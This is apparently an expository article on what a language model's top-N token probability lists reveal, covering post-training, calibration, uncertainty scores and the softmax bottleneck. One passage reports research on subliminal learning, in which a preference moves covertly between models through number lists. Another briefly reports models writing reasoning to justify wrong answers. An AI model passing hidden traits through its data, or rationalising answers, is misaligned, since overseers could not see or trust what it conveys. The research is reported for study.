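Here $H$ is the entropy of the whole output and $N$ is its length in tokens. A model that always splits its probability evenly among three tokens has a branching factor of 3. The first step of the Washington example has an entropy of 1.32, which is equivalent to a choice among 3.7 equally likely options.

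Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. The branching factor was two to five times lower in the post-trained versions. At the start of an answer, it was up to ten times lower, at 1.2 instead of 12. The researchers used a top-p filter of 0.9, which leaves out the least probable tokens, so a token can appear on a top-20 list without contributing to the branching factor.

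Both kinds of model also usually became more predictable as the answer went on. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards certain openings, such as "Sure", after which even the original model would have had few options. To test this, they had the original Llama 3 70B write answers, but let a small post-trained model supply a word whenever the larger model's top token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and they lowered the branching factor. This supports the explanation, though the substituted words may also have added content, not just a style of opening.

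In another experiment, Yang and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to exam questions, kept each answer up to the 25th or the 200th token, and resampled the rest. Accuracy fell substantially in both cases. They concluded that the model commits to one path and makes more errors if it has to leave that path late.

The experiment doesn't quite test that, because the model could choose the same token again. If the original next token had a probability of 0.95, the model would pick it again 95% of the time. If the original answers were also sampled, with the same settings, then resampling the rest should leave the average accuracy unchanged, because the new endings come from the same distribution as the old ones. The drop suggests that something else differed, perhaps the settings or the way the original answers were selected, so it is weak evidence about what happens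 when a model has to continue from its second-ranked token.

### Fine-tuning that keeps the alternatives

Training on example answers can remove alternatives even without a reward. Each example shows one next token, and training raises that token's probability and lowers the probability of all others, including any that would have been just as good. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose a method that raises the example token's probability but preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the other tokens.

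At each position, the method takes the original model's ten most probable tokens and removes the example token $y$, which leaves a set $A$. It then rescales the probabilities in $A$ to sum to one, both for the original model ($\hat q$) and for the model in training ($\hat p$), and minimises

$$-\ln p(y) + \mu \sum_{v \in A} \hat q(v)\,\ln\frac{\hat q(v)}{\hat p(v)}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is zero if the rivals have the same proportions as before, and $\mu$ sets its weight. If the example answer is "Olympia", the other five tokens in the Washington example start with a total probability of 0.669, of which Seattle has 60.5%. Training can raise Olympia to 0.95 without a penalty if those five tokens keep their proportions, which gives Seattle 60.5% of the remaining 0.05, or 0.030.

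Wang and colleagues measured how many tokens with a probability of at least 0.05 in the original model fell below 0.001 after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on a general set of instructions pushed 3.7% to 13.3% of them below that level, depending on the model. With LP-SFT, the share was 0.8% to 1.8%.

The new method also did less damage to the models' abilities. These are results for Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematics, programming and general instructions:

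| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, one attempt | 69.5% | 51.6% | 64.2% |
| MATH-500, any of 16 attempts | 89.4% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2021–2026, one attempt | 7.0% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| AIME 2021–2026, any of 32 attempts | 26.1% | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| MMLU | 80.5% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the surviving alternatives, but these may not explain all of it. On MATH-500, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 17.9 percentage points with a single attempt and by only 3.6 with sixteen. If losing alternatives were the only cause, the drop should have been larger with sixteen attempts, where a model can use its alternatives, though sixteen attempts also left less room for a difference. Some of the benefit may come from staying closer to the original model. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general instructions,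 ordinary fine-tuning gave better results on mathematics than the method did.

### Calibration before and after post-training

To measure calibration, a tester sorts answers into groups by their probability, then compares the average probability in each group with the share of right answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual summary, the expected calibration error:

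$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $n$ is the total. Suppose 100 answers have an average probability of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have an average of 0.6 and 60 are right. The gap is 0.10 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the error is 0.05.

Models are generally well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits this finding to several papers, including Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the finding for multiple-choice questions and adds that calibration can get worse even while accuracy improves. But it relies on the GPT-4 report for this, so it provides no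 new evidence about newer models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own than when a user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the probability the model assigns to it must be wrong in at least one of them.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why calibration appears. Training on next tokens penalises any systematic gap between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data, provided the model can easily correct the gap. To correct it for whole answers, the model needs an estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. The theory therefore predicts calibrated answers after the first phase of training or after fine-tuning on examples, but it makes no such prediction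 for reward training. Reasoning before the answer can also break the mechanism, because the model may not be able to estimate the distribution of its answers before it has reasoned.

The prediction for fine-tuning on examples seems to conflict with *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, which attributes overconfidence to this stage as well as to reward training. Both could be right, because a model can perfectly match the frequencies in its example answers, but those frequencies no longer reflect anyone's uncertainty if the answers were always the best available response.

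Reward training does not have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* uses a reward that depends on the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. How reward training affects calibration seems to depend on what the reward encourages.

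Measurements also depend on the prompt. Even how the space before an answer letter is handled affects calibration, so comparing a model before and after post-training requires keeping such details the same.

When a model is overconfident in its preferred answers, it gives the alternatives too little probability. Suppose that a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 on average but is right only 75% of the time. The other answers share the remaining 0.05, yet one of them is right in 25% of cases. An alternative that this model puts at 0.03 may therefore be right more than 3% of the time.

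Wagner and Abend think it is a mistake to call this a failure of the model. Someone who is 70% sure of a birth date and has to name one should name that date every time, so a model that aims to answer well should also give that date a probability above 0.7. They may be right about what the model should do, but anyone who reads a top-N list for signs of doubt needs to know that post-training may have hidden them.

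### Several right answers or none known

A list without a clear favourite can mean that several answers are right. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks Llama 2 for the name of a president, and the top token has a probability of only 0.377. Many presidents' names would be correct, so they share the probability.

An alternative's probability can also reflect a lack of information. One list that Wang and colleagues print shows the candidates for the last digit of a page number in a journal reference, after the digits "23". The tokens "1", "3", "5", "7" and "9" each have a probability of 0.198, though only one can be right. The model may have learned that articles often start on odd-numbered pages, but it had no information about this article.

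A list in which one token is far more probable than the rest can be just as misleading. Ma and colleagues also asked Llama 2 about the future of the universe, which is an open question in physics. The model gave its answer a high probability, apparently because it had learned only one hypothesis. A user who relied on the top probability would trust this answer more than the name of a president.

Ma and colleagues argue that the softmax removes the information needed to tell such cases apart. A model that has met a question three times, with three different answers, may give the same probabilities as one that has met it 3,000 times with the same three answers equally often. The logits, they suggest, are higher in the second case. Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits $z_k$ at a position and calculates the model's lack of knowledge as

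$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k + 1)}$$

Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. But EU is 2/40 = 0.050 for the first pair and 2/60 = 0.033 for the second. Another score, AU, resembles entropy and measures how evenly the candidates share the evidence. Together, the two scores sort tokens into four types, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with an answer to a medical question:

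| | One token stands out (low AU) | Several tokens are close (high AU) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low logits (high EU)** | a drug name repeated from earlier in the answer | "Chromium", recommended for diabetes |
| **High logits (low EU)** | "has been", a fixed phrase | a comma that other words could replace |

One of their tests bears directly on whether the second-ranked token is a valid answer. The models had to name the emotion in a tweet, and many tweets had more than one correct label. A right second label earned a point, while a wrong one could lose a point. The entropy rule gave two labels when entropy was high, and LogTokU gave two when EU was low. These are the normalised scores:

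| Model | Always one label | Always two | Entropy decides | LogTokU decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.5% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.2% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.0% | 64.3% | 69.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 71.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2% | 83.1% | 84.0% | 89.1% |

A second test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. LogTokU scored 69.7% to 79.8%, and entropy scored 64.0% to 72.5%. In this test, though, LogTokU was calculated as 1/(AU × EU), and Ma and colleagues counted answers with low AU and high EU as reliable. The answer about the universe has low AU and high EU, so the test doesn't show that the method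 would catch it.

LogTokU also has a theoretical problem, because raising all the logits equally changes no probability and so can't change the training loss. Ma and colleagues reply by splitting the loss into several terms, one of which limits the size of the logits. But the terms still add up to the original loss, which stays the same when all the logits rise equally. Training might raise the logits on familiar topics as a side effect, since the same weights produce all of them, but the loss doesn't require it. The evidence for LogTokU is therefore experimental and covers only Llama 2 and Llama 3.

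The method needs logits, which hosted services that return only log probabilities don't provide. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead trains another model to imitate the hosted one and reads the imitator's logits. But if the overall level of a model's logits depends on its training history, the imitator's level may be weak evidence of what the hosted model has learned.

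### Predicting errors from the shape of the list

Even if nobody can say why a particular list is flat, the lists might still show which responses contain errors. To test this, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, trained a small neural network with 5 million parameters. Its input is the 20 log probabilities at every position in a response, along with five summary figures such as the entropy of the alternatives. The input doesn't include the words, so the network's output depends only on the shape of the lists and how that shape changes over the response.

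The training data consisted of about 60,000 responses that earlier projects had labelled as correct or as containing false or unsupported statements. These responses came from four kinds of task: chat, summarisation, answering questions and describing data. The test covered ten kinds, including mathematics, symbolic reasoning and programming. Shapiro and colleagues scored the network with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect responses so that a detector can't do well by always giving the more common label.

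| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Average entropy of the list | 32.9 |
| Perplexity (from the average log probability) | 34.0 |
| Average entropy without the selected token | 42.9 |
| Average change in the top contest's entropy | 48.0 |
| Lettuce, a detector that reads the text | 64.0 |
| HALT | 67.0 |

Averaging one figure over the whole response was no better than chance, since guessing in proportion to the labels would score about 51. The sequence of lists was much more informative. Length predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so it doesn't explain the result.

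HALT scored 59.3 with only the selected token's log probability at each position, 63.5 with five entries per position, 65.8 with ten and 67.0 with 20. The alternatives therefore add some information about errors beyond the selected token's probability, but most of it comes from entries near the top of the list.

HALT, a detector trained on one model's lists, did not work well on another's. Its score fell from 67.0 to 54.0, only slightly better than guessing, when the lists came from Qwen 2.5 7B instead of Llama 3.1 8B. Worrying lists seem to look different from model to model.

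In the main test, the researchers fed Llama responses it hadn't written and recorded the probabilities it gave to each next token. When Shapiro and colleagues tested HALT on answers that Llama wrote itself, the AUROC was 0.90 on one set of questions about short passages, 0.65 on another and 0.59 on news summaries. So the shape of the lists can predict errors well on some tasks and barely at all on others. It also flags only the response as a whole, without showing which alternative would have been right.

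### Comparison with the words people supply

Psychologists have long used cloze tasks, in which people fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. Ranking the words by the share of people who gave each one produces a list much like a model's. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 responses each. Since a word may consist of several tokens, the study compares only the first token of each word.

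Models usually suggest suitable words in this task, but their rankings can differ greatly from people's. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) concludes that the two sets of predictions differ in both words and meanings. Adjusting the temperature can't fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

The comparison works best near the top of the list. If 3% of people would give a word, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 participants does. People may therefore sometimes give a word that ranks tenth for a model, even if it never appears in the human data.

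The disagreement also doesn't mean that the model predicts text badly. People filling a gap offer a word that comes to mind, while the first phase of training rewards a model for matching what writers wrote. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* notes that, for sentence endings, models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 seem to estimate a word's predictability better than human responses do. Most of the evidence for this comes from reading times. A word can therefore be easy to read even though few people would have suggested it, so a low rank in the human list is not enough to dismiss a model's alternative as noise.

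## How unsupported tokens get into the list

Some entries on a top-N list are noise, but the usual descriptions of the list hide this. OpenAI's guide calls every entry an alternative that the model "considered", and *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026), which presents a tool for viewing log probabilities, refers to the alternatives "the model was considering". "Consider" can mean at least three things here.

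### Three meanings of "considered"

At minimum, a token's presence in the list means that the model gave it some probability. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so a top-20 list has 20 entries whether the question has one sensible answer or fifty.

A stronger meaning is that the model would sometimes write the answer and continue coherently. "Sports" has a probability of 1.39% for the headline about the tennis champion, so the model would write it about once in 72 samples at temperature 1. The list shows how often the model would write the token, but not whether the text after it would make sense.

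The strongest meaning is that the model represented the answer internally before writing it. A top-N list can't show this, because it contains only the final scores. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the answer to the bus question had strong internal support but never appeared in 1,000 samples.

Conversely, a model may readily give an answer that it never evaluated beforehand. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chat system asked to think of an object writes each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than picking an object and sticking to it as a person would. Many objects may still fit at the end.

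Suppose the answers so far describe a stringed instrument that a person can carry. The user gives up and asks for the object, and the system replies "a violin". If the user regenerates the reply, the system may say "a guitar", which fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the system had chosen an object at the start. A top-N list for the final reply might give both instruments high probabilities, although neither was the secret object during the game.

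Shanahan and colleagues take no position on what the model represents internally. The model might have leaned towards the violin from the third question on and still produced "guitar" in some samples. They also note that a system could settle on an object by writing it down in hidden text, as a model with a reasoning trace can do. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application to show students that a model without such notes has not settled on an object.

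### Probability spread over unlikely tokens

Training pushes models to put some probability on every token. The loss for each token of the training text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a model incurs a huge loss when the next word is one it gave almost no probability.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture of two distributions:

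$$p(\text{token}) = \lambda\,p^*(\text{token}) + (1-\lambda)\,q(\text{token})$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next token in text, and $q$ spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token gets a probability of about one in ten million from $q$. The leftover "Polit" in OpenAI's headline example had a probability of about one in nine million. If only three tokens could come next, the other 17 places on a top-20 list would go to tokens whose probability comes entirely from $q$. Some of these could then look like hits under a loose matching rule, such as one that counts any token sharing three characters with the answer.

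Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a much simpler model, which counts how often each word follows the previous four. Without smoothing, its text made sense locally. They then smoothed it by mixing in an even distribution over all words, which gave some probability even to words that had never followed the previous four in its data. As soon as the model drew one of these words, the text turned into nonsense, because the next step started from a phrase the model had never seen and had only the even distribution to draw from.

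Modern models can often recover from an odd word because they generalise from similar texts, and their small probabilities aren't evenly spread, as the handwritten digits in the distillation experiment showed. Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture an idealised assumption, but it still gives a useful sense of scale. Even if $\lambda$ were only 0.8, spreading the remaining 0.2 evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give each token a probability of about four in a million. Hedging of this kind can explain the lowest entries in a list where one token has nearly all the probability, but not an entry with 1%.

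### Limits of the output layer

One explanation is that a model can't set its tokens' logits independently, because they all depend on the same vector $h$. In GPT-2, $h$ has roughly a thousand numbers, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so changing $h$ to raise one token's logit also changes others. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give an example in which $h$ is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens. The third column below is a distribution that the text might really follow, and the last is the closest the model can get to it:

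| Token | Stored number | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The logits are the stored numbers multiplied by $h$, which is 2.55 here. Since A's stored number lies between the other two, its logit does too, for any value of $h$. The model can't give probability to both B and C without giving some to A. Token A never appears in this position, yet it ranks second with a probability of 0.33, above a token that does appear. More training wouldn't help, because the model already has the best value of $h$.

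Finlayson and colleagues use this to look for such errors. For each token, they check whether a distribution that gives it zero probability would have led training to the same output, and they limit how wrong the model's probabilities can be. If no such distribution exists, the token must be a genuine continuation. In the example, B and C pass this test and A fails, even though A is more probable than C.

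They tried the method on GPT-2 models. For the opening "Taylor", it removed some implausible tokens and kept plausible ones that ranked below them, which no cutoff based on probability could do. With cautious sampling settings, the method made the output of all four model sizes more similar to human text. For the largest, the similarity score rose from 87.1 to 89.6. At other settings, no method was best for every size. Human judges preferred the method by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another.

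The gains were small, but the method did better when it used more information about the output layer, so that layer probably causes some of the errors. It is less clear how many it causes in current models, whose vectors are longer but still much shorter than their vocabularies. Finlayson and colleagues also cite work on a related problem, which found that tokens that cannot rank first for any $h$ are rare in practice.

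### Unrelated tokens that rise together

If two tokens have similar stored vectors, anything that raises the probability of one should also raise the probability of the other. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, looked for such pairs among tokens with no apparent connection. They told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct that it loves owls and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" came first, and the most probable number in the rest of the distribution was "087". They then told the model that it loves the number 087 and asked the same question. "Owl" rose from 1% into the five most probable tokens. When they used the number 23 instead, "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

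Zur and colleagues call such pairs entangled and attribute them to the softmax bottleneck. The trick worked for 12 of 18 animals, which suggests that an irrelevant word in the prompt can move an answer to the top of a list. It doesn't show that numbers often appear among the top 20 answers to a question about animals, since "087" was far down the distribution.

Striking pairs are also easy to find by searching through hundreds of numbers. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured all combinations of 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in two Llama 3.1 models. If entanglement were general, the numbers that become more likely when the prompt names an animal should also make that animal more likely when they appear in the prompt. The average correlation between the two effects was 0.109 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.085 in the 70-billion-parameter one, and a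 correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation. The correlation between the similarity of the stored vectors and how much a number raised an animal's probability was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger. In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, the positive association between animals and numbers disappeared.

Similar stored vectors alone don't seem to be enough for a number in the prompt to raise an animal's probability. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) compares the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, whose stored vectors are nearly identical. Telling the model that it loves a number raised the probability of 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-trained version, but of only one in the base version. Alternatively, the base model may not treat "you love" as an instruction. Chauhan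 and Shah suggest testing a neutral phrase such as "the number is", which would help separate the two explanations.

They also tested 56 animals in the trained version, but the results are hard to interpret. The ratio was above 1 for 52 animals, meaning they became more probable, but the difference was positive for only 41. These conditions are equivalent, so the two counts can't come from the same probabilities.

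*was it owl a dream 1*, a LessWrong post, analyzes the published data and finds that the change in a number's logit depended mostly on the animal and much less on the number. For peacocks, the logits of the most affected numbers all rose by about 9, while for octopuses even the best number's logit fell slightly. The "entangled" numbers might therefore just be the extremes of a noisy distribution. The author spent one night on this work and calls it inconclusive.

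Zur and colleagues proposed entanglement as an explanation for subliminal learning, in which one model, prompted to love owls, writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. When they excluded tokens with a probability below 0.05 when generating the lists, the success rate in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. Improbable tokens therefore seem to contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation.

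Later work gives entanglement a smaller role. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect persisted without any entangled tokens in the training data. They explain the effect as the second model learning to shift its internal state in one direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the new preference. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement had an effect with number lists, but not the main one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that small changes of context can dramatically alter subliminal learning.

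The spread of a preference through training is therefore weak evidence for how often unrelated tokens rise together in a next-token distribution, though some may still do so.

Velmurugan's experiments also provide evidence on whether a model represents an answer before writing it. A model computes $h$ in a series of steps called layers. Velmurugan ran a model on two prompts that named different numbers, copied the internal state from one run into the other partway through, and checked which prompt the final animal scores followed. The copied state's influence, measured from 0 (none) to about 1 (full control), was 0.04 at the halfway point in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the larger one.

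Applying the model's own output layer to the unfinished state gave a different result. In both models, its scores were less than half as informative as the final ones until more than 70% of the way through. In the larger model, the state therefore largely determined the answer before the output layer could decode it well, which a search for readable answers alone would have missed.

### Preferences for a letter or a position

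In multiple-choice tests, a letter can rank high because the model favours that letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of questions. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. If a model had no preference, its score should hardly change. These are some of the results on MMLU, as percentages of correct answers:

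| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the answers in their original order, but overtook it when the correct answer was always A. In a sample where each letter was correct equally often, Llama 30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The letter picked most often differed between models, even between models of different sizes from the same family, so a pattern in their shared training data can't be the whole cause.

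A model that favours option A may be responding to the letter or to the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. In another test, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. They measured bias by calculating the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four percentages. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 percentage points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the model's bias came mostly from the letters themselves.

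Position mattered more for some other models. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and in the two larger Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three tests. Simple instructions didn't remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias, which was 4.5 points when it reasoned step by step and 6.1 when the prompt warned it about the order.

Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of each letter as the product of a preference for the letter and support for the option's content, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model's letter preferences match Llama 30B's choices and it has no information about a question, so each option's content has equal support. Its list would show A at about 0.35 and D at 0.16. It would show the same probabilities for every such question, even though they look like a ranking of the answers.

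The problem is worse in surveys, which have no correct answers to compare with. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to a range of models. All of them strongly favoured the option labelled A, and instruction training made little difference. When the researchers averaged each model's responses over every order of the options, the base models gave all the options nearly equal probability, so most of their apparent preference among the answers had come from the labels or the order.

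Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, so current models may have weaker preferences. But letter probabilities depend on more than the order of the options. *Look at the Text* cites work in which typos, swapped words and additional options affected models' choices.

### Where to stop reading

Since the list always fills up, a reader has to choose a cutoff. The simplest is a fixed number of entries. Another is a total probability, as in a top-p filter, where the reader stops once the probabilities add up to that total. A third, min-p, keeps every token with at least a chosen share of the top token's probability.

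Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, propose a rule with nothing to choose. It keeps every token whose probability is at least

$$L = \sum_i p_i^2$$

$L$ is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is high when one token dominates and low when many share the probability. It cannot exceed the top probability, so the rule always keeps at least one token. The formula uses the whole distribution, but a top-20 list is usually enough because squaring makes small probabilities negligible. If the 20th entry has a probability of 0.001 and the unlisted tokens total 0.05, they can add at most 0.00005 to $L$.

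For the six tokens in the Washington example, $L$ is 0.310 at temperature 1, so the rule keeps Seattle and Olympia. This is how many tokens each rule keeps at different temperatures:

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three entries | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total of at least 0.9 (top-p) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| At least 10% of the top probability (min-p) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| p-less | 1 | 2 | 2 |

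At temperature 1, a fixed N of 3 and the top-p rule both keep "The", which isn't a city. Min-p also keeps Tacoma, which isn't the capital. At temperature 0.5, p-less removes Olympia, the correct answer. The model's logits are the same in all three columns, so changing the temperature can remove an entry from the list without any new evidence.

The rules can also discard good continuations. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". A top-p rule of 0.95 removes everything else, including "was", although "My name was" is good English. Min-p at 10% and p-less would do the same, because no other token can have a probability above 0.04. After the single word "The", by contrast, top-p keeps over ten thousand words. Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed a cutoff that falls as the entropy rises and never exceeds a small fixed value, so it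 can't remove a token with a probability of several percent.

Finlayson and colleagues proved that a cutoff can, in principle, guarantee that every token above it is a genuine continuation. Suppose the model never understates a token's true log probability by more than $\delta$. The other tokens then keep at least a share $e^{-\delta}$ of their true probability, which limits how much any one token can gain at their expense. No token's probability can be too high by more than

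$$1 - e^{-\delta}$$

If $\delta$ were 0.1, the limit would be 0.095, and Seattle, Olympia and "The" would all exceed it, so all three would be genuine continuations. If $\delta$ were 0.5, the limit would be 0.393, and only Seattle would exceed it. Nobody knows the value of $\delta$ for a real model.

Even a known $\delta$ would show only that people sometimes write the token in that position, not that it is correct. The other rules have the same weakness because they use the probabilities and ignore what the tokens mean. Tan and colleagues treat the model's own distribution as the best available estimate of which token is correct. That may be reasonable for generating text, which is what they tested, but it assumes what a reader of alternatives wants to check. Checking whether an entry has support requires evidence from outside the list, such as what the model writes after it.

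### How displays can mislead readers

Berry's viewing tool colours each token of a response by its probability. Tokens above about 70% have no colour, and less probable ones range from pale yellow to deep red to mark where the model was "uncertain". But a low probability may reflect only a choice between wordings, like the tie between "is" and "My" in OpenAI's television example, so someone checking facts could easily mistake a red word for a doubtful claim.

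Berry compares responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to the same question about the writer Italo Calvino. The 26th token of Gemini's response had a probability of 11.76%, and the 26th token of GPT-4o's had a probability of 49.27%. Berry interprets this as a sign that different parts of the same subject are difficult for the two models. But the responses may already differ before that token, so the two lists may show continuations of different texts.

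The tool also counts 281 positions where the two models chose different tokens, although GPT-4o's response had fewer than 300 tokens. One extra word near the start shifts everything after it, so most of these differences may have little to do with what the models say about Calvino. The tool counts 399 "uncertain" positions, which is also the number of tokens in Gemini's response, so it may be counting every token, however probable.

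The lists show that the text could have turned out differently, as Berry wants readers to see. But the tool's panel can't show whether a listed token has a sensible continuation or played any part in the model's computation before the final scores. "Next most probable tokens" would be a more accurate label for the panel than alternatives the model was considering.

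## How to test whether an alternative is supported

The list for the Washington question shows that the invented model gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.331 and "Tacoma" 0.055, but it doesn't show whether the model has any basis for either answer. Finding that out takes further requests to the model or access to its internal state. The test that takes the least work needs only one extra request per alternative.

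### Forced continuation

After the tester starts the reply with the alternative, the model may just complete the answer, as when "Ken" becomes "Kennewick". It may also defend the answer or retract it, for example by writing "Tacoma is one of the state's largest cities, but the capital is Olympia".

Completion is the weakest of these results because it shows only that the token begins an answer. It does filter out fragments such as "Polit", which turns into an answer already on the list. Retraction is more informative, but the reply must be long enough to include one. If the prompt asks for one word, the reply may end right after "Tacoma". Asking for a sentence of explanation solves this but changes the prompt, so the tester has to request a new list.

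A model's defence of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is supported, because models can rationalise almost anything. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who pushed models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote out reasoning to support them. Newer reasoning models do this too. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish tokens they wrote from tokens someone else supplied, which may be part of the cause. Once a reply starts with "Tacoma", the model has to continue a text that has already named Tacoma, and most such texts stay consistent with the answer they have given.

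The tester therefore needs to compare the alternative with an answer known to be wrong, such as "Spokane". Suppose the invented model retracts "Spokane" in 30 of 50 sampled continuations, "Tacoma" also in 30, "Seattle" in 10 and "Olympia" in none. Tacoma does no better than the known wrong answer, while Olympia does much better. If the model had never retracted any of the four cities, the test would give no evidence that Olympia is supported.

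Retractions also change the answer probabilities, provided the tester used the original prompt. A reply that starts with "Seattle" and ends with Olympia counts as Olympia. If every retraction in the example ends with Olympia, Olympia's probability rises by 0.405 × 0.2 + 0.055 × 0.6 + 0.020 × 0.6 = 0.126, from 0.477 to 0.603. Seattle's falls from 0.441 to 0.360.

Even a consistent retraction shows only which answer the model assigns more probability to after it has written a few more words, so a model that has firmly learned a misconception will retract the correct answer.

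### Rewording and reordering

In this test, the tester asks the same question in several ways and records the alternative's probability each time. These are invented results for four prompts:

| Prompt | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Washington state? | 0.405 | 0.331 | 0.055 |
| Name the capital of Washington state. | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
| Which city is Washington state's capital? | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
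| The capital of Washington state is | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.002 |

Across the four prompts, Olympia's probability stays between 0.33 and 0.45. Tacoma's highest probability is 45 times its lowest, so its place on the first list probably depended a lot on the wording. It is better to report the range than the average, because Tacoma's average of 0.038 comes almost entirely from two of the prompts and would hide this variation.

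The tester should also reorder lettered options, since some models give extra probability to a particular letter or position. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option under every letter once.

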